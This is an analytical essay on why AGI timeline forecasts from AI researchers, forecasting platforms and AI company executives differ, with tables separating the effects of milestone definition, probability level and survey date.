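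*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) began a fairer test by putting the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of Anthropic's employees think AI could by then handle four fifths or more of what they now do at work, while only 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs. The question about work isn't a matched milestone, because a programmer at Anthropic and a nurse are predicting the automation of different jobs. The discovery question is much closer to one, and its deadline is four years away, but people will have to agree on which discoveries deserve a Nobel Prize.

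## Converting the three sources to one milestone

Four published comparisons come close to converting the sources to one milestone, but none uses the same milestone, the same point on the distribution and the same month for researchers, platforms and executives. A full conversion therefore requires combining figures from several places and making some assumptions.

### What the published comparisons match

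80,000 Hours matches the forecasts only on probability. Its table lists the date by which each of five groups gives AGI a 25% chance, with a note on the definition beside each date, but it doesn't adjust the dates for differences in definition. The note for company leaders reads "Unclear definition". The forecasts were also made at different times, between 2022 and January 2025. 80,000 Hours says researchers would probably have given earlier dates in 2025 than in 2023, but it doesn't estimate how much earlier.

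One of the notes wrongly says that Samotsvety, the small forecasting team, used the same definition as Metaculus. The team had forecast only an adversarial Turing test. The table gives 2029 as Samotsvety's 25% date and 2047 as the date for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. A reader would attribute the whole 18-year gap to disagreement between two groups of skilled forecasters, although the groups were forecasting different milestones.

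*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, sets the researchers' 2047 and 2116 beside Metaculus's 2033 without converting them to a common milestone. It instead offers a way to sort forecasts by stage. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then becomes part of widely used products, and later changes the economy. So someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

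Sorting forecasts this way helps only if each one goes into the right stage. The review says that FAOL requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Anyone who relied on the review would attribute the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL to slow adoption by employers. The review's broader conclusion, that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, is better supported, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data still give very different dates.

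An older Epoch AI review compares forecasts at three points on the distribution. Its figures for researchers and Metaculus both come from 2022, so their collection dates nearly match as well.

| Chance of AGI | Researchers (ESPAI) | Metaculus | Researchers later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2025 | 4 years |
| 50% | 2059 | 2039 | 20 years |
| 90% | 2148 | 2193 | −45 years |

The researchers gave later 10% and 50% dates than Metaculus but a much earlier 90% date, so they look more optimistic if only the 90% dates are compared. Epoch AI filled in missing values by fitting curves, so the 90% dates may be rough, but even the gap between the 10% and 50% dates changes by a factor of five.

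Epoch AI then averaged these forecasts with three others, weighted by how much its staff trusted each one, and got a median of 2045. According to the review, the forecasts define AGI differently, so 2045 isn't a date for any particular milestone.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) is the only one of the four that tries to match the milestone. The forecasting company charted the medians of 15 forecasters, including Amodei, Hassabis and the Metaculus community. The shared milestone is AI that can do *most* purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, which is easier to satisfy than the "all" in the title.

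FutureSearch matched the definitions by choosing forecasts that seemed close enough and plotting them unchanged. The companion post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), says the selection was generous and treats a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work as roughly the same milestone. The author also rounded the forecasts to four collection dates and had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. The chart includes the Metaculus forecast, even though its definition includes a robot that builds a model car, and omits surveys of researchers.

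The chart is more useful for showing how forecasts change. Between 2025 and 2026, Amodei and the Metaculus community both moved their dates later. Then everyone on the chart who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The executives' dates from January 2025 may therefore be out of date too, and may be off in a different direction from the researchers' dates.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used an executive's own milestone, so its conclusion needs no conversion. It made Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI precise enough to test, worked out what would have to happen up to 2027 for the prediction to come true, and concluded that it probably wouldn't. Both organisations were discussing the same system, so most of their disagreement must be about how AI will progress rather than how the milestone is defined. However, this is one organisation's judgement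 and can't represent the views of the thousands of researchers who answered ESPAI.

### Splitting the raw gap

The date a group gives depends on who is answering, what milestone they are asked about, which point on the distribution they report and when they answer. The raw gap between researchers and executives can be written as

raw gap = definition + statistic + collection date + residual.

The first term is the change in the gap when both sides switch to the same milestone. The second is the change when both report the same statistic, such as a median. The third is the change when both answer in the same month. The residual is the gap that remains after all three changes.

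The first three terms don't have fixed sizes, because each depends on which changes have already been made. Suppose that Amodei's "as early as 2026" means a 10% chance by 2026 and, purely for illustration, that his milestone is HLMI. The researchers' median for FAOL is 90 years later. To match him, we have to replace FAOL with HLMI and the median with the 10% date, and we can do this in either order. The figures from Grace and colleagues give:

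| Order | Definition | Statistic | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone first: 2116 → 2047 → 2027 | 69 years | 20 years | 1 year |
| Statistic first: 2116 → 2037 → 2027 | 10 years | 79 years | 1 year |

With the first order, definition explains about three quarters of the gap. With the second, it explains about a ninth. Both calculations are correct.

The order matters because the number of years that the FAOL wording adds to the HLMI date depends on the probability level. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the published method, FAOL comes 20 years after HLMI at the 20% point (2051 against 2031), 63 years after it at the 50% point, and 733 years after it at the 80% point.

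Averaging the two orders would attribute 39.5 years of the gap to the definition and 49.5 to the statistic, but the average is only a convention. The residual is one year in either order because both calculations end by comparing 2027 with 2026. It would change with a different target milestone or a different point on the distribution.

### From the survey milestones to office work

A suitable common milestone is an AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all non-physical work. This is close to LEAP's and FutureSearch's definitions of AGI, and like Amodei's "powerful AI", it doesn't need a body. The calculation uses 2028 as an illustrative date for the executives. That year is within the range company leaders gave in January 2025 and is OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher, but no executive has given it as a median for this milestone.

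ESPAI didn't ask about this target, so LEAP's experts have to stand in for the researchers. The first calculation uses their median of 2050, which is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

| Milestone | Median year | Years after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 2116 | 88 |
| HLMI | 2047 | 19 |
| Nearly all non-physical work (LEAP) | 2050 | 22 |

Matching the milestones removes 66 of the 88 years between FAOL and the executives' date, or 75%. But it widens the 19-year gap between HLMI and the executives' date by three years.

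Those three years may come only from the time between the surveys. ESPAI's respondents put HLMI 24 years away in 2023, and LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The evidence is a small set of predictions, and the 2022 forecast of HLMI in 38 years doesn't fit. But if some experts do give a customary number of years, asking about AGI instead of HLMI may hardly change their answers.

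We can't assume the definition explains all 66 years either, because LEAP's experts answered two and a half years after ESPAI's respondents. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL median moved 48 years earlier. If it had moved by the same amount again by spring 2026, to 2068, the change of definition would account for only 18 of the 66 years. If it hadn't moved, the definition could account for all 66.

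Data from ESPAI's 2024 round would narrow this range, but AI Impacts doesn't give new medians for HLMI or FAOL in its announcement, so we keep the 2023 figures in the table. Todd cites a 2054 date from the 2024 round for a famous open problem in mathematics, four years later than the 2023 answer. We therefore can't assume that the 13-year shift in HLMI between 2022 and 2023 happened again.

Using LEAP's experts also changes who is answering, because economists and policy specialists make up about half of the weighted panel. ESPAI's own answers can be used as a check, but the evidence from them is mixed.

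The answers about narrow tasks suggest an earlier date than 2050. Researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks even odds of being feasible within ten years, or by 2033. If "nearly all" means about 85% and those tasks are typical of office work, the target could be met as early as 2033, five years after the executives' 2028. But AI Impacts didn't choose the tasks as a representative sample of work. Many are small pieces of a job, and an AI could do most of them without being able to do the whole job.

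The answers about whole occupations suggest a later date. 80,000 Hours reports that the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. HLMI would include that job, yet the median researcher who was asked about HLMI in the same format gave it a 30% chance by 2043. Anyone who treats the milestone as a list of occupations would probably use odds closer to 10%, since AI research is on the list.

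LEAP's date is the better basis for the conversion because its panelists read a definition close to the target. The ESPAI answers show that the same researchers might have given a date more than ten years earlier or later than LEAP's, depending on whether the question led them to think about tasks or jobs.

The executives' dates need converting too. Amodei's powerful AI has to beat the most capable people, which is a higher standard than beating professionals, as the target requires, so his date for the target should be the same or a little earlier. The AGI in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work. If office work makes up most of the economy, that is less than the target's nearly all non-physical work, and a date for the charter's AGI would have to move later. These corrections are probably small next to 22 years, and they partly cancel if we treat the company heads as a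 group.

### Taking the robot out of the Metaculus question

The Metaculus median for general AI was 2033 in February 2026, five years after the executives' 2028. Converting it to the target milestone means removing the model car requirement, which can only make the date earlier, and replacing four tests with nearly all non-physical work, which will probably make it later.

If the two-hour Turing test is the last condition AI meets, removing the car condition leaves the date at 2033, so the lower end of the correction is zero.

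For the upper end of the robotics correction, we can use Metaculus's easier question on "weakly general" AI, which has no robotics condition. In October 2022, forecasters put the easier milestone six years away and the harder one 18 years away, so removing the robotics condition and easing the other tests together cut the wait by two thirds. Cutting the seven-year wait from 2026 to 2033 by the same proportion gives about 2028. We use the proportion because subtracting the full 12-year difference from 2033 would put AGI in 2021. The correction for robotics is therefore between zero and five years, which puts the adjusted date between 2028 and 2033. The correction is probably less than five years, since the easier question also has a lower standard for conversation and doesn't test programming.

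There is some evidence that robotics delays the date. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032, only about a year before their median date for general AI. But a household robot has to work in many different homes, while the AGI question requires assembling a car successfully only once.

After this correction, the platform's date is zero to five years later than the executives' date of 2028. If the executives' date is 2027, the platform's is one to six years later. If it is 2030, the platform's is between two years earlier and three years later.

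The number of years to add for the wider range of work is much harder to estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that platforms have to set narrow, checkable criteria, which are easier to meet than a broad definition and so tend to produce early dates, but it doesn't estimate the size of this effect. FutureSearch's chart uses Metaculus's forecast unchanged as a forecast about cognitive labour, which in effect assumes that the two corrections cancel.

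The LEAP superforecasters' conditional median of 2047 could serve as a rough upper limit on the Metaculus crowd's date for the target milestone. The LEAP question covered nearly all non-physical work, and in 2022 superforecasters gave much later dates than the Metaculus crowd, so the crowd's date for the target would probably be well before 2047.

The converted Metaculus date could therefore be anywhere from 2028 to the mid-2040s, and its remaining gap with the executives could be anywhere from zero to well over a decade. Removing the robotics requirement also widens the gap between Metaculus and the researchers. Metaculus's 2033 date is 14 years before the HLMI median, but an adjusted date of 2028 to 2033 is 17 to 22 years before LEAP's 2050.

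### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how many years later the experts' date is than the executives' as we change one assumption at a time. The last column uses LEAP's experts and the matched milestone.

| Assumption | FAOL | HLMI | Matched milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive date of 2028, conditional LEAP median | 88 | 19 | 22 |
| Executive date of 2027 | 89 | 20 | 23 |
| Executive date of 2030 | 86 | 17 | 20 |
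| Unconditional LEAP median (2057) | 88 | 19 | 29 |
| 25% dates, with 2026 for company leaders | 35 | 6 | 13 |
| AI has to beat top experts (adds 5 years) | 88 | 19 | 27 |
| Panel recognises AGI 5 years late | 88 | 19 | 17 |
| Panel recognises AGI 10 years late | 88 | 19 | 12 |

The executives' date matters least, since moving it from 2027 to 2030 changes every gap by the same three years. Using the unconditional median matters more, and it is the fairer comparison. With that median, matching the milestone makes the gap ten years wider than it is for HLMI.

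Using 25% dates shrinks all the gaps. For FAOL, a straight line between Adamczewski's 20% and 50% points gives a 25% date of about 2061. 80,000 Hours reports a 20% chance of FAOL by 2079, 28 years later than Adamczewski's figure, and using that date would make the first gap in that row larger. The 13-year gap in the last column uses LEAP's conditional 25% date of 2039. Using the unconditional date of about 2042 would make it 16 years.

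Raising the standard from good professionals to the best people in each field makes the experts' date later by an unknown amount, so the five years in the table are only an illustration. Judging by their dates, Lifland and colleagues think AI could go from SAR to beating top experts at virtually everything within months, because they expect AI to speed up its own development. Someone who doubts this speed-up could reasonably add ten years instead of five.

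A delay before the panel recognises AGI works in the opposite direction, because executives are usually predicting when such a system will first exist. If recognition takes five years, a panel date of 2050 means the panel expects the system in 2045. Todd writes that official validation of AI's Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, even though mathematicians have clear rules for judging a proof. Five years is therefore plausible for a looser milestone, and ten seems possible. The 20 to 40 years factories took to gain from electricity are not a guide, because the panel can recognise AGI before companies reorganise around it.

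The experts' matched date is later than the executives' in every row. Compared with FAOL, matching removes 63% to 86% of the gap, although some of that reduction comes from the later collection date rather than the definition.

The finding that matching the milestones doesn't narrow the gap from HLMI is less reliable. It fails if recognition is delayed by more than three years, or by more than ten if we use the unconditional median. It would also fail if researchers judged the target by ESPAI's narrow tasks.

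The remaining gap varies widely with the combination of assumptions. An executive date of 2030 and a ten-year delay would leave 10 of the 22 years. An executive date of 2027, the unconditional median and the higher standard of skill would raise the gap to 35 years. Using 25% dates with a ten-year delay leaves the smallest gap, three years. To close the gap between medians completely, recognition would have to take an implausibly long 22 years with the conditional median or 29 with the unconditional one.

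The answers in the survey by Sacher and colleagues can be compared without conversion. Anthropic's staff and the American public were 52 percentage points apart on whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but they differed much less about the consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Members of the public are not AI researchers, so the 52-point gap can't be converted into a residual for ESPAI. But differences in wording or collection date can't explain the gap, so AI company staff and outsiders can disagree widely even when they answer the same question.
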